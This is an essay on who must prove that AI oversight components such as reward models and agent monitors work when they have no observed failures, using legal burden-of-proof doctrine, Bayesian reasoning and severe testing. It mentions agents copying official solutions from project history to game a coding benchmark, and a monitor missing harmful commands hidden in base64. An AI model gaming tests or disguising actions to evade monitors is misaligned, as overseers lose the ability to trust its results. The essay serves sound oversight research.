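# Who bears the burden of proof when an AI oversight component has no observed failures

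## What an oversight component is and what counts as its failure

An oversight component is a part of an AI system, or of its training process, that judges what the system does. Examples include reward models, classifiers, monitors and human reviewers. When such a component has no known failures, some people would trust it until somebody finds one, and others would ask its owner for positive evidence that it works before anyone relies on it. This dispute over who has to produce the evidence is hard to settle without knowing what would count as a failure and who would notice it.

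### What the components do

A classifier sorts text or actions into categories, such as requests that a chatbot may answer and requests that it should refuse, and other software then acts on the label. A monitor checks a running system, usually an AI agent, which is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions such as running commands and editing files. Many monitors are themselves language models that the developer gives a transcript of the agent's actions and asks whether it contains misbehaviour. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that reviews the tool use and internal reasoning of the company's coding agents after a session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a longer chain that starts with probes on a model's internal activations,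 continues with a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and ends with a human response. People are slow and expensive, so human reviewers in such a chain mostly see the cases that the automated parts flag and rarely see the ones they let through.

Reward models are used during training, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing a rule for what makes an answer good. A reward model learns human preferences from these comparisons, and RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

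The developer then trains the reward model on those choices. The usual recipe, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The gap between the numbers for two answers gives the probability that a person would pick the first:

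P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about 88 percent. Training minimises the penalty −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the comparisons. The penalty is about 0.13 when the answer that people chose leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so training pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding 100 to every score would change none of them. A high score therefore predicts that people would pick that answer over lower-scoring ones, but doesn't show that the answer is good. Developers can measure the model's held-out accuracy by checking its predictions on comparisons that they kept out of training.

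In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human judgement enters only through the earlier comparisons, which makes the reward model what Lambert calls a proxy objective. Suppose the people who made those comparisons tended to pick confident answers, and the reward model therefore scores confident wrong answers too highly. Training will then produce more of them and raise the average score, which a developer who looked only at the scores would see as progress.

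### Faults, failures and observed failures

Engineers of dependable computing systems have long distinguished a defect from the event it causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. A fault is the cause of a failure, and it can lie dormant until some input activates it. For an oversight component, a fault is a defect that will produce a wrong result on some inputs, whether or not those inputs have occurred yet, and a failure is an event in which the component gives a wrong result in use. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains that failure concerns software in execution, while much of software assurance consists of examining requirements, specifications and code, which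 can reveal faults without running anything.

An observed failure is one that someone has detected and recorded as a failure. For example, a monitor might be unable to recognise harmful commands written in base64, an encoding that represents data as ordinary text characters. The monitor has this fault from the start, but it first fails when an agent encodes a harmful command and the monitor lets it through. That failure is observed only if someone later finds the command, works out that it was harmful, and records that the monitor let it through, and any of these steps may never happen.

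People can disagree about whether something was harmful even when they have all the facts. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a service can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, who may realise this only from the consequences, so failures "may require judgment to identify and characterize." Specifications for oversight components are often loose ("flag misbehaviour"), which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Companies also need a procedure for recording incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, describes one for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases, and came with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the preceding six months.

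Those six reports are about models, and a model's failure differs from a failure of the component that oversees it. If an agent deletes a customer's files and the monitor flags the deletion, the agent has failed but the monitor has worked. A perfect monitor can therefore have a log full of alerts, and a log can be empty because the monitor is useless.

### Three situations behind a clean record

A clean record is a history of use or testing with no observed failures. A component can have one because it gave the right result every time, so there were no failures to observe. Even then, it may contain faults that no input has yet activated, like the base64 fault before any agent tried the trick.

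A record with no observed failures can also arise because failures occurred and nobody detected them. *Hodoscope* (2026), a paper on finding misbehaviour without deciding in advance what to look for, describes such a case. Some agents taking a coding test had run a command that lists a project's history and copied the official solution from that history. A language model acting as judge classified the command as "a routine investigation step." It identified the problem only after the researchers gave it the issue report that described the exploit. Without that outside report, the judge's record would not have shown this failure. The researchers also found a previously unknown leak of the same type in another coding benchmark, Commit0, where it had inflated the scores of five models.

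Failures of this sort may be common. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential failures of deployed AI systems look like ordinary operation, and that organisations get used to them before recognising them as hazards. Some of these failures also weaken the checks that would have caught them, for instance when users stop verifying answers after getting many good ones. Their perspective piece gives no estimate of how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible and the coding-test case fits it.

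An oversight component may also have no observed failures because nobody looked for them. Sometimes the component never ran on the relevant cases. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of documentation for software developers, states that the system covers requests made through one of the company's programming interfaces but not those made through another, where only other safety checks apply. The absence of alerts on the uncovered requests is therefore no evidence about them either way. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study of monitors that review agents' actions after the fact, recommends that AI companies publish, among other things, the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. More often, the component ran but nobody checked its verdicts, particularly its verdicts that nothing was wrong.

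These situations can overlap, since failures may have occurred where nobody looked. A reader cannot tell from the statement "no observed failures" alone which of them applies.

### Misses and false alarms

A monitor can be wrong in two directions. It can pass a harmful action, which is a miss, or flag a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, define a rate for each:

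- Miss rate = harmful cases that the monitor passed ÷ all harmful cases
- False alarm rate = harmless cases that the monitor flagged ÷ all harmless cases

A monitor can easily achieve a low miss rate at the expense of a high false alarm rate, or the reverse. For example, a monitor that flags everything misses nothing. Yang and colleagues tested 22 language models as monitors and found that models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a moderate negative correlation between the two rates (−0.54).

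Both formulas divide by a number that has to come from outside the monitor. Its output shows how many cases it flagged and how many it passed, but not how many were actually harmful. Yang and colleagues name the lack of reliable information about which cases are harmful as the key difficulty in measuring monitors, so they built cases whose answers they could establish beforehand. They assembled 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and paired each with a harmless response to the same task. To show that a misleading hint had swayed a model, they kept only questions that the same model answered correctly without the hint and wrongly with it. They counted a model as gaming a task's rules only if two experts independently agreed that it had.

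In live use, no one supplies the correct answers for checking an oversight component's output, and a flag cannot substitute for them. According to OpenAI's documentation, a flag means only that an agent's actions need review, and the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. Evidence of failure therefore has to come from elsewhere, and one possible source is user behaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unknown kinds of misaligned behaviour from the way people respond to it. That evidence comes from outside the component, though it can reveal only what users react to.

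Medical researchers know the same problem from diagnostic tests. Catalog of Bias' *Partial reference bias* describes a study of whether a type of scan could identify malignant lung nodules, in which only patients with a positive scan could have the biopsy that would show whether a nodule was malignant. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example in which some patients with normal scans also have biopsies. Of 500 patients who have a scan, 100 have abnormal results; 75 of these have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal results, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal results and 50 with normal results have the disease,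 so the scan detected only about 57 percent of cases. If nobody with a normal scan had a biopsy, the scan would appear to have detected all 50 known cases, however many it had missed.

### A monitor with no known misses

The same structure appears in a simple example. A monitor has processed 1,000,000 actions of an AI agent and has no known misses.

In version A, people discover harmful actions only when the monitor flags them. Nobody samples the actions it passes, and no complaint or visible damage ever leads back to one, so a miss can never enter the record. If 300 of the actions were harmful, a monitor that flagged all 300 and one that flagged only 30 would both have zero known misses. Reviewers do check flagged actions, so the record can show that a monitor flags too many harmless actions, but never that it misses harmful ones.

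In version B, investigators who did not rely on the monitor confirmed that 300 of the actions were harmful, and the monitor had flagged all 300. Any miss among those 300 would have appeared in the record, so the absence of misses puts a statistical limit on how high the miss rate is likely to be for harmful actions of the sort that the investigators find. It does not limit the false alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged all 1,000,000 actions would also have caught all 300.

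It matters how the investigators found their 300 cases. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is a real example of version B. GovAI objects that this shows little if employees catch only the obvious cases. Developers can also create the harmful cases themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. The developers then know the right answer from the start, but the result applies to real attacks only to the extent that the synthetic ones resemble them, and GovAI asks companies to make sure that they do.

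When a monitor has checked a million actions with no known miss, some people conclude that its use is justified, and that anyone who calls it unreliable should produce a harmful action it let through. Others hold that whoever wants to rely on the monitor must first show that it catches harmful actions, perhaps in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Until then, they say, nobody has to produce a counterexample.

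## Burden of proof, standard of proof and presumption

Both sides in this dispute appeal to the burden of proof. Whoever bears it must supply evidence for a claim, and loses the point if the evidence falls short. People often confuse it with the standard of proof and with presumption. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. A presumption is what people accept by default until someone meets the burden of overturning it. Even lawyers struggle with these terms. *McCormick on Evidence*, an American treatise, calls presumption the "slipperiest member of the family of legal terms", except for burden of proof.

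### How courts use the three notions

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The court presumes that the defendant is innocent, so she can win without calling any witnesses. In an ordinary civil trial in the United States, the plaintiff usually has the burden, but the standard is lower. The plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Suppose the evidence makes it 80 percent probable that a cashier stole from her employer. A criminal court should acquit her, while a civil court hearing the employer's claim for the money should find against her. The accuser has the burden in both courts, so the results differ only because of the standard of proof.

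Lawyers also divide the burden of proof into a burden of production and a burden of persuasion. The burden of production, as Kaplow explains in *Burden of Proof* (2012), concerns how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, to the required standard, by the end of the trial. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, illustrates the difference with a manslaughter trial under Dutch law. The prosecution has to persuade the court that the accused killed the victim and meant to. If the accused claims self-defence, he only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, such as a witness who says that the victim threatened him with a knife, and the prosecution still has the burden of persuasion.

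Suppose the prosecution then finds a witness who says the accused had time to run away. The defence will probably lose unless it responds. Walton, following the legal theorists Prakken and Sartor, calls this pressure a tactical burden, and it moves back and forth as each side brings new arguments. If a researcher shows that a monitor misses commands written in base64, the monitor's owner comes under a tactical burden to fix the gap or explain why it doesn't matter. This doesn't settle whether the researcher or the owner had the burden of persuasion to begin with.

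Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, show that the standard of proof doesn't determine who has to produce evidence. In their example, both parties to a lawsuit have the same reliable evidence of whether the defendant was negligent, such as an undisputed videotape. The court hasn't seen it, and everyone knows that the plaintiff will win if nobody presents it. If the defendant doesn't present the tape, the court can conclude that it shows negligence, since he would otherwise have played it. This holds whether the court needs to be 1 percent sure or 99 percent sure. An owner who could easily measure a monitor's misses, but offers no results when they would decide the matter, invites a similar suspicion, though a weaker one, since the owner may never have run the test.

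Kaplow asks what a burden of proof is meant to achieve. Its strictness determines how a court's mistakes divide between wrongly punishing people and wrongly letting them off. Courts mostly judge past acts, and their rules matter largely because people anticipate them. If weaker evidence is enough for liability, the law deters more harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones. Kaplow therefore rejects the idea that one threshold, such as 50 percent, suits every kind of case, and suspects that 50 percent is appealing largely because no other number is an obvious choice.

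He treats licences differently, because an authority that grants one is deciding about future conduct. Like a doctor choosing whether to operate, it should weigh the benefits and harms of each outcome as well as the probabilities. A company deciding whether to rely on a monitor is in much the same position, because it needs to know how the monitor will perform from now on, not whether it did something wrong in the past.

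### Presumptions and arguments from ignorance

Walton analyses a presumption as an inference from a fact and a rule. In his example from English law, a person is caught carrying tools made for burglary. The fact is that he had the tools, and the rule, from the Theft Act, is that having them counts as evidence that he meant to use them for burglary. The court accepts that he had this intention unless he offers evidence of another purpose, so the presumption moves the burden of producing evidence onto him.

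A presumption fills a gap in the evidence so that a trial or discussion can go on. Walton holds that if the evidence were enough to prove the conclusion, nobody would need to presume it. People who trust a monitor until someone finds a failure can argue that it has no known failures, and that a component with no known failures should be presumed reliable. They might defend this rule by saying that such components usually turn out to be reliable, which is an empirical claim that needs support. Or they might say that work has to go on and nobody can test everything first, which is a practical reason to use the monitor but not a reason to believe that it works.

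The first defence relies on an argument from ignorance, which infers that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. Walton points out that such an argument can be reasonable, although logic textbooks traditionally list it as a fallacy. For example, historians have searched tombstones, accounts of military campaigns and other sources without finding a Roman soldier who was decorated after his death, so they can conclude, until a counterexample turns up, that the Romans didn't give such decorations. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) discusses a similar argument that quintozene, a fungicide, does not harm people. That conclusion rests partly on the lack of any demonstrated harm, but also on experiments.

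Walton contrasts such cases with the accusation that someone is a spy. The historians had looked in places where decorations would probably have appeared, but spies work in secret. An innocent person therefore has almost nothing to show in her defence, and her failure to disprove the charge is no evidence for it. A monitor's clean record is evidence that it works only to the extent that such a record is more probable if the monitor works than if it doesn't. When nobody checks the actions that the monitor passes, a clean record is no evidence about what it missed.

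### Two arguments about one component

The case for trusting a component with no known failures runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows of a failure of this component.
2. Whoever alleges a defect has to show it.
3. Nobody has shown one.
4. Therefore the component should be trusted.

The case for withholding trust has the same shape:

1. Whoever deploys the component asserts that it is fit for its purpose.
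2. Whoever asserts something has to prove it.
3. Nobody has proved that the component is fit for its purpose.
4. Therefore trust should be withheld.

The premises of the first argument show at most that the critics haven't established a defect, not that there is none. The cashier's acquittal means that the prosecution didn't meet its standard of proof. A bank considering her for a job can still legally ask for references. To conclude that people should trust the component, the argument needs the further premise that people should trust a component unless someone has shown a defect, which is the presumption in dispute.

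The first premise of the second argument is open to challenge. A company might deploy a monitor and claim only that it is better than nothing, and the company would then have much less to prove. The conclusion is also ambiguous. If withholding trust from a monitor means switching it off, the agent runs with no monitor, which could be worse. If it means keeping the monitor on but not dropping any other check because of it, the company loses little besides the cost of those checks. The second reading is much easier to defend, and it distinguishes running a monitor from relying on it.

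Both arguments depend on some version of the rule that whoever asserts must prove, but both sides are asserting something. Suppose "it works" means that the monitor will catch at least 95 percent of harmful actions over the next year, and "it will fail" means that it will catch fewer. Both are predictions about the same future actions, and each is the negation of the other. Wording doesn't settle who must prove their claim, since either side can phrase its claim negatively. A supporter can call the monitor "free of serious faults", and a critic can call it "not reliable". Applied evenly, the rule gives each side a burden, and if neither can meet it, the rule doesn't decide between them.

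A critic might reply that she predicts nothing and only doubts the owner's claim. That position is fair, and it requires no evidence that the monitor will fail. But the owner can equally doubt any claim that the monitor is unreliable. Walton describes how discussions get stuck when one party says "you prove it" and the other says "you disprove it". He suggests letting one proposition stand for the time being so that the discussion can continue, but the parties still have to decide which one.

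One counterexample can prove that a monitor has a defect, while no number of successes can prove that it has none. This asymmetry is seldom a reason to ask the critics for evidence, because the dispute is usually about how often the monitor misses harmful actions, not whether it ever does. A single miss refutes the claim that the monitor never misses, which hardly any owner would make, but it barely affects the claim that the monitor catches 95 percent. To show that the monitor falls short of 95 percent, a critic needs a sample of harmful actions with known answers, and an owner needs the same thing to show that it doesn't.

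### Why a decision can't wait for the evidence

An engineer who is asked whether the monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions can say that she doesn't know, or that she thinks it about 60 percent likely. She doesn't have to answer yes or no. But suppose that people at her company read a sample of the agent's sessions each week, and the company is considering letting the monitor replace them from Monday. On Monday they will either read the sessions or not. If the company postpones the decision, they keep reading, so postponing has the same effect that week as deciding against the monitor. The company could compromise, for example by halving the sample, but that is also a decision, and the engineer may still be just as unsure when it takes effect.

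In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) give the example of a man who needs a longer ladder to clean the gutters. His brother has one, but the man doesn't know whether it is safe. He shouldn't climb it without good evidence that it is, though he can stay agnostic about its safety. The claim that the ladder is safe bears the burden of proof because he might act on it, and a fall would be far worse than dirty gutters. When somebody only wants to know the truth, the burden is even, because any evidence that makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount.

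Aijaz and colleagues also separate a duty to have evidence from a duty to supply it. They compare this to a visa, which a visitor to the United States always needs but only sometimes has to show. A company that relies on a monitor needs good evidence for doing so even if nobody ever asks for it. Whether the company must also publish that evidence or give it to a regulator is a separate question. If a company met the first duty but refused the second, outsiders could not tell it apart from a company that had never tested anything.

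The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that scholars of argumentation had taken the burden of proof from law too hastily. A court needs a threshold because it has to reach a verdict. People who discuss a question often only want to adjust how strongly they believe something, so there may be no threshold for anyone to meet. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends borrowing the concept, using an example set outside court from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only if persuaded that it would be profitable. If M stays in doubt, A loses, and B may win without saying anything. Wigmore called A's burden "the risk of nonpersuasion".

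Wigmore's example shows that burdens of proof exist outside court, but it also fits Hahn and Oaksford's point, since M has to decide what to do with the money. Two researchers who are curious about a monitor's miss rate can report their estimates without deciding what to do, but the company that has to act on Monday needs to know what it will do if the evidence remains inconclusive. Placing the burden of proof settles what the company will do in that case.

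### Reasons for placing the burden

Asserting something doesn't determine who bears the burden of proof, so other considerations must. Four come up repeatedly in law and in the debate about AI: who holds the evidence, who can test more cheaply, who creates the risk, and what the existing arrangement is. They can be applied to a monitor that has been running for a year and to a new one that a company wants to introduce.

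Courts often give the burden to the party with better access to the facts. Hay and Spier mention that a person sued over a debt has to show that he already paid it, since he can produce a receipt while the lender would struggle to prove nonpayment. In the United States Tax Court, taxpayers generally have the burden because they know their own finances. The owner of a monitor also has better access to the facts. It has the logs, knows how it built the monitor, and can run the monitor on any transcript. For the monitor already in use, the owner also has a year of the agent's actions, which outsiders can't see without the owner's permission.

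A party that holds the evidence can choose which parts to present. Hay and Spier assume that a court sees either all of the evidence or none, partly because an opponent would supply whatever one side left out. Critics of a private monitor usually can't supply what its owner leaves out. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that developers who choose their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest, and proposes mandatory liability insurance so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment. If the owner has the burden, somebody else needs enough access to check the evidence it presents.

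The cost of testing can be put into a formula. In Hay and Spier's model both parties know what the evidence shows, so the party with the burden presents it only if it is favourable, and the other party presents nothing. Giving the challenger the burden therefore costs money only when there is a fault to show, and giving it to the owner costs money only when there isn't. If the aim is to keep the expected cost down, the challenger should have the burden when

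P(fault) × challenger's cost < P(no fault) × owner's cost

In ordinary lawsuits this comparison usually favours defendants. If 90 percent of people obey the law and proof costs the plaintiff 50 percent more than the defendant, the left side is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 and the right side is 0.9, so the plaintiff should have the burden before any facts are presented. If testing a monitor costs an outsider ten times as much as it costs the owner, the challenger should have the burden only if the probability of a serious fault is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. Someone who is 85 percent confident in the monitor still sees a 15 percent chance of a serious fault, and so should ask the owner for the evidence.

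This model leaves out a good deal, including that an owner that has never tested its monitor doesn't know what the evidence shows, so it can't save the expense when the results are bad. Costs also depend on what is being tested. The owner can probably measure the overall miss rate more cheaply than a critic can, but a security researcher who has just invented a new way to disguise commands can test it in an afternoon, and the owner may never think of it. It seems sensible to divide the work as the Dutch court does. The owner would have to persuade people that the monitor is good enough overall, and a critic with a specific doubt would have to produce some evidence for it before the owner had to respond.

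Another common view is that whoever exposes other people to a risk should have to justify it. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the United States government's NTIA, argues that because companies release AI systems, they should be responsible for proving, on an ongoing basis, that the systems perform as claimed. Applying this view to oversight components takes some care, because a monitor is there to reduce a risk that comes from the agent. Adding a monitor creates little new danger unless the company gives the agent more freedom, or removes human reviewers, because it believes the monitor will catch problems. A company that does this with a new monitor should have to justify the added risk. If the monitor is already in use, a critic who wants to switch it off without a replacement is also proposing something risky and should have to justify it.

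Of the four considerations, only the existing arrangement clearly treats the two monitors differently. It favours keeping the monitor already in use, but for the new monitor it favours whatever the company did before. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop whose theory Walton discusses, held that there is a presumption in favour of existing institutions and prevailing opinions. His critics suspected special pleading on behalf of the Church. The law has no single default. Kaplow notes that people need permission before they may drive, but may go about their lives unless a court commits them to an institution.

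An oversight component already in place deserves some deference because replacing it costs money, other systems may depend on it, and people have some experience with it. But being in place can't count for much by itself. Otherwise a company could install an untested monitor on Friday and claim on Monday that its critics had the burden of proof. A year of use should count as evidence only if failures during that year would have been noticed.

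For the new monitor, all four considerations place the burden on the company that wants to rely on it. For the monitor in use, the first two do too, as does the third if the company has already relaxed other checks. The existing arrangement is a reason to leave that monitor on while the company gathers evidence, but not to give it more to do.

### The debate over proving models safe

In *Reframing the burden of proof*, an online forum post from April 2023, Akash (2023) argued that companies should have to prove their AI models safe, rather than auditors having to prove them dangerous. This is the same question applied to whole models. Some people working on evaluations seemed to assume that a model was safe if evaluators found nothing wrong. Akash had heard it suggested that companies should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities, couldn't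 find a problem.

Akash gave three main reasons against this. First, the possible harm, including the permanent disempowerment of humanity, was far greater than the benefit of having safe AI a few years earlier. Second, tests might never become good enough to find every danger, especially in a model that hides its intentions. Third, developers had more money, expertise and access than any independent auditor. The third reason combines two of the considerations above, who holds the evidence and who can test more cheaply, and applies to oversight components with little change. The first is weaker for a component whose failure would only be a nuisance, such as a spam filter.

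One commenter agreed with the norm but thought "proof" was the wrong word and suggested "burden of evidence". The commenter expected that in practice companies would report something like "we put x resources into red teaming and didn't find any problems". (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) This sensible correction concerns the standard of proof, since the company would still have to supply the evidence. The original difficulty remains, because the main evidence is still that no problems were found. But the company would at least have searched, and could describe how, so others could judge whether the search was likely to find any problems that existed.

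Another commenter said Akash's standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, amounted to a ban on AI development because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. Akash replied that regulating AI was different from banning it. But the commenter had a point, since a required standard that no developer can meet stops them all, whatever its supporters intend. *Taking control* (2023), which proposes prohibiting the most powerful systems unless developers provide positive evidence of safety, concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety."

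Later proposals kept the burden on developers and described a standard they might be able to meet. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would require evidence that a developer's activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety, and adds that governments need to be able to evaluate what developers submit. Such a threshold is easier to apply to an oversight component than to a whole model, since "misses at most 5 percent of these harmful actions" is a narrower claim than "is safe".

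One of Akash's critics feared that strict rules might let a less responsible company deploy artificial general intelligence before a responsible one. Another thought that only large companies with compliance departments would be able to develop AI. The first worry is strongest when the rules are voluntary or apply only in some countries, since careful developers would then accept delays that careless ones avoid. If the rules bind everyone and are enforced, careless developers should find it harder to produce the required evidence, though small companies may still struggle with the expense.

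A badly placed burden of proof for oversight components could favour carelessness even when the rules bind everyone. Suppose a company must prove that a monitor is reliable before switching it on, but may run an agent with no monitor at all. The rule would then penalise companies for adding monitors. A better rule would require proof when a company relies on the monitor, for example by withdrawing human review or giving the agent access to more systems. It would also require a company that runs an agent with no monitor to justify doing so.

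## When finding no failures is evidence that there are none

If finding a failure would make a component look worse, then searching and finding none must make it look at least slightly better. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people who distrust clean records often cite, is therefore false as a general rule. This evidence may be very weak, though, because its strength depends on how likely the search was to expose a bad component.

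### Silence and Bayes' rule

Econlib, an economics website, quotes a short proof of this by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. Call it silence when a search finds no failures. Before the search, the probability that the component is adequate is an average of the two values it could take afterwards, each weighted by how likely that outcome is:

P(adequate) = P(adequate | silence) × P(silence) + P(adequate | failure found) × P(failure found)

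If finding a failure would lower the probability that the component is adequate, then searching and finding none must raise it, unless the search had no chance of finding a failure. This is because the probability before the search is an average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the rise:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | adequate) ÷ P(silence | inadequate)

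The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding no failures if the component is adequate, divided by the probability of finding none if it is inadequate. Suppose an engineer thinks a component is 50 percent likely to be adequate and assumes that an adequate component would show no failures. If her search had a 5 percent chance of exposing an inadequate component, it had a 95 percent chance of finding no failures in one. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, and multiplying her initial odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio raises her estimate from 50 percent to about 51 percent. If the search had a 95 percent chance of exposing an inadequate component, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, and her estimate rises to about 95 percent.

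The result also depends on where she starts:

| Chance that the search exposes an inadequate component | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 51% | 90% |
| 50% | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 95% | 69% | 95% | 99% |

In practice, an adequate component may fail now and then. If the strong search would find a failure in an adequate component 20 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio drops from 20 to 16, which makes little difference. The chance that the search finds no failures in a bad component matters far more.

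In a 2009 paper, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober argued that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" can't be literally true, and that a charitable reader should take it to mean that absence of evidence is usually not much evidence of absence. Fossils are one of his examples. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once existed, but so few animals leave fossils that people may well never find one. A gap in the fossil record therefore counts against common ancestry, but only slightly. The slogan is approximately right whenever a search would probably have found nothing either way.

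Sober also discusses a fishing example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone pulls up a net, sees that every fish in it is longer than ten inches, and concludes that the lake has no smaller fish. If the net's holes let smaller fish escape, the catch would have looked the same whether or not the lake had any. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, and the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence holds in this case.

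In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer argues that probability isn't all that matters. He points out that geologists who study the distant past often reason from missing evidence even when they had little hope of finding any. He thinks they are entitled to do so because the gap gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That is a good reason to investigate a monitor's clean record, for example by asking whether anyone would have noticed a miss, but not to rely on the monitor before someone has answered that question.

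### The two versions of the monitor example

Version A of the earlier example, where people learned of harmful actions only when the monitor flagged them, has the same problem as Eddington's net. The record would look the same whether the monitor had caught all 300 harmful actions or only 30. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so an engineer who started at 50 percent should stay there, and another million actions handled the same way wouldn't change her estimate.

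In version B, the monitor had flagged all 300 harmful actions that independent investigators confirmed. A monitor that missed 1 percent of harmful actions of the kind these investigators find would have about a 95 percent chance of missing at least one of the 300. The record is therefore at least about 20 times as likely if the monitor misses none of these actions as it is if the monitor misses 1 percent or more. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely before seeing the record would then be at least 95 percent confident that the monitor misses none.

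The same record can be strong evidence about one fault and no evidence about another. If none of the 300 actions was a command written in base64, a monitor that misses every base64 command would have had the same perfect score. The engineer should then be confident that the monitor catches plain commands, but has learned nothing about whether it catches encoded ones.

A company in version A can get better evidence by having people read a random sample of the actions that the monitor passed. Suppose the engineer thinks it equally likely that the monitor caught all 300 harmful actions or only 30. In the bad case, 270 harmful actions are among the roughly one million that passed. A sample of 1,000 has only about a 24 percent chance of including any of them, so finding nothing harmful raises her confidence that the monitor caught all 300 from 50 percent to just 57 percent. When harmful actions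 are this rare, a clean sample of that size is weak evidence. A sample of 10,000 has a 93 percent chance of including at least one, so finding nothing raises her confidence to 94 percent, or to 79 percent if the readers recognise only half of the harmful actions they see.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024) makes a similar demand without assigning probabilities to claims. She holds that people have evidence for a claim C only to the extent that C has passed a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". She calls this probability the test's severity. If nobody has done anything that would have exposed the flaw, there is no evidence for the claim, however well it fits the data. In the engineer's case, the strong search has a severity of 95 percent and the weak search has a severity of 5 percent.

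Both accounts use the chance that the search exposes an inadequate component, but to answer different questions. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) distinguishes claims that are well tested from claims that are highly probable. In the table above, an engineer who starts out 90 percent confident that the component is adequate and runs the weak search ends at about 90 percent, so she thinks it is probably adequate although it has hardly been tested. A colleague who starts at 10 percent and runs the strong search ends at 69 percent, so his component is well tested, but he still has considerable doubt about it. A Bayesian can agree with Mayo that the engineer's weak search contributed almost nothing, but they disagree about whether her 90 percent belongs in a report on the evidence.

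Mayo's approach has a practical advantage in a dispute between an owner and a critic, because they can often agree on whether a test would have caught a given fault, even though they may never agree on a starting probability. But a company deciding whether to stop human review also needs to estimate how likely the monitor is to be bad.

The accounts can also disagree when testers choose which results to present. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, warns that cherry picking and repeated testing can make false conclusions frequent. For example, a company might try its monitor on 20 sets of attacks and publish one set on which the monitor missed nothing. If an inadequate monitor has a 5 percent chance of passing any single set without a miss, the published result seems to have a likelihood ratio of 20. But if the results are independent, that monitor has a 64 percent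 chance of passing at least one of the 20 sets. The severity of the whole exercise is therefore 36 percent, compared with 95 percent for a single set chosen in advance.

Some Bayesians hold that once the data are in, results that could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant. Mayo objects that this leaves them unable to penalise cherry picking. A careful Bayesian can answer by treating the company's selection as part of what happened. The evidence is then that a company with 20 sets to choose from found one clean set to publish, which has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 and raises the engineer's confidence from 50 percent to 61 percent. Mayo's method and the Bayesian one both give a sensible result, provided that the engineer knows about the other 19 sets.

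### Anomalies that stop counting as failures

A record of no failures also loses its value as evidence if people relabel the failures. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), a piece on Mayo's website, makes the general point that people aren't taking evidence seriously if they will find a way to read any data as agreeing with their hypothesis. Competent people who follow procedure can slowly come to do this without being dishonest.

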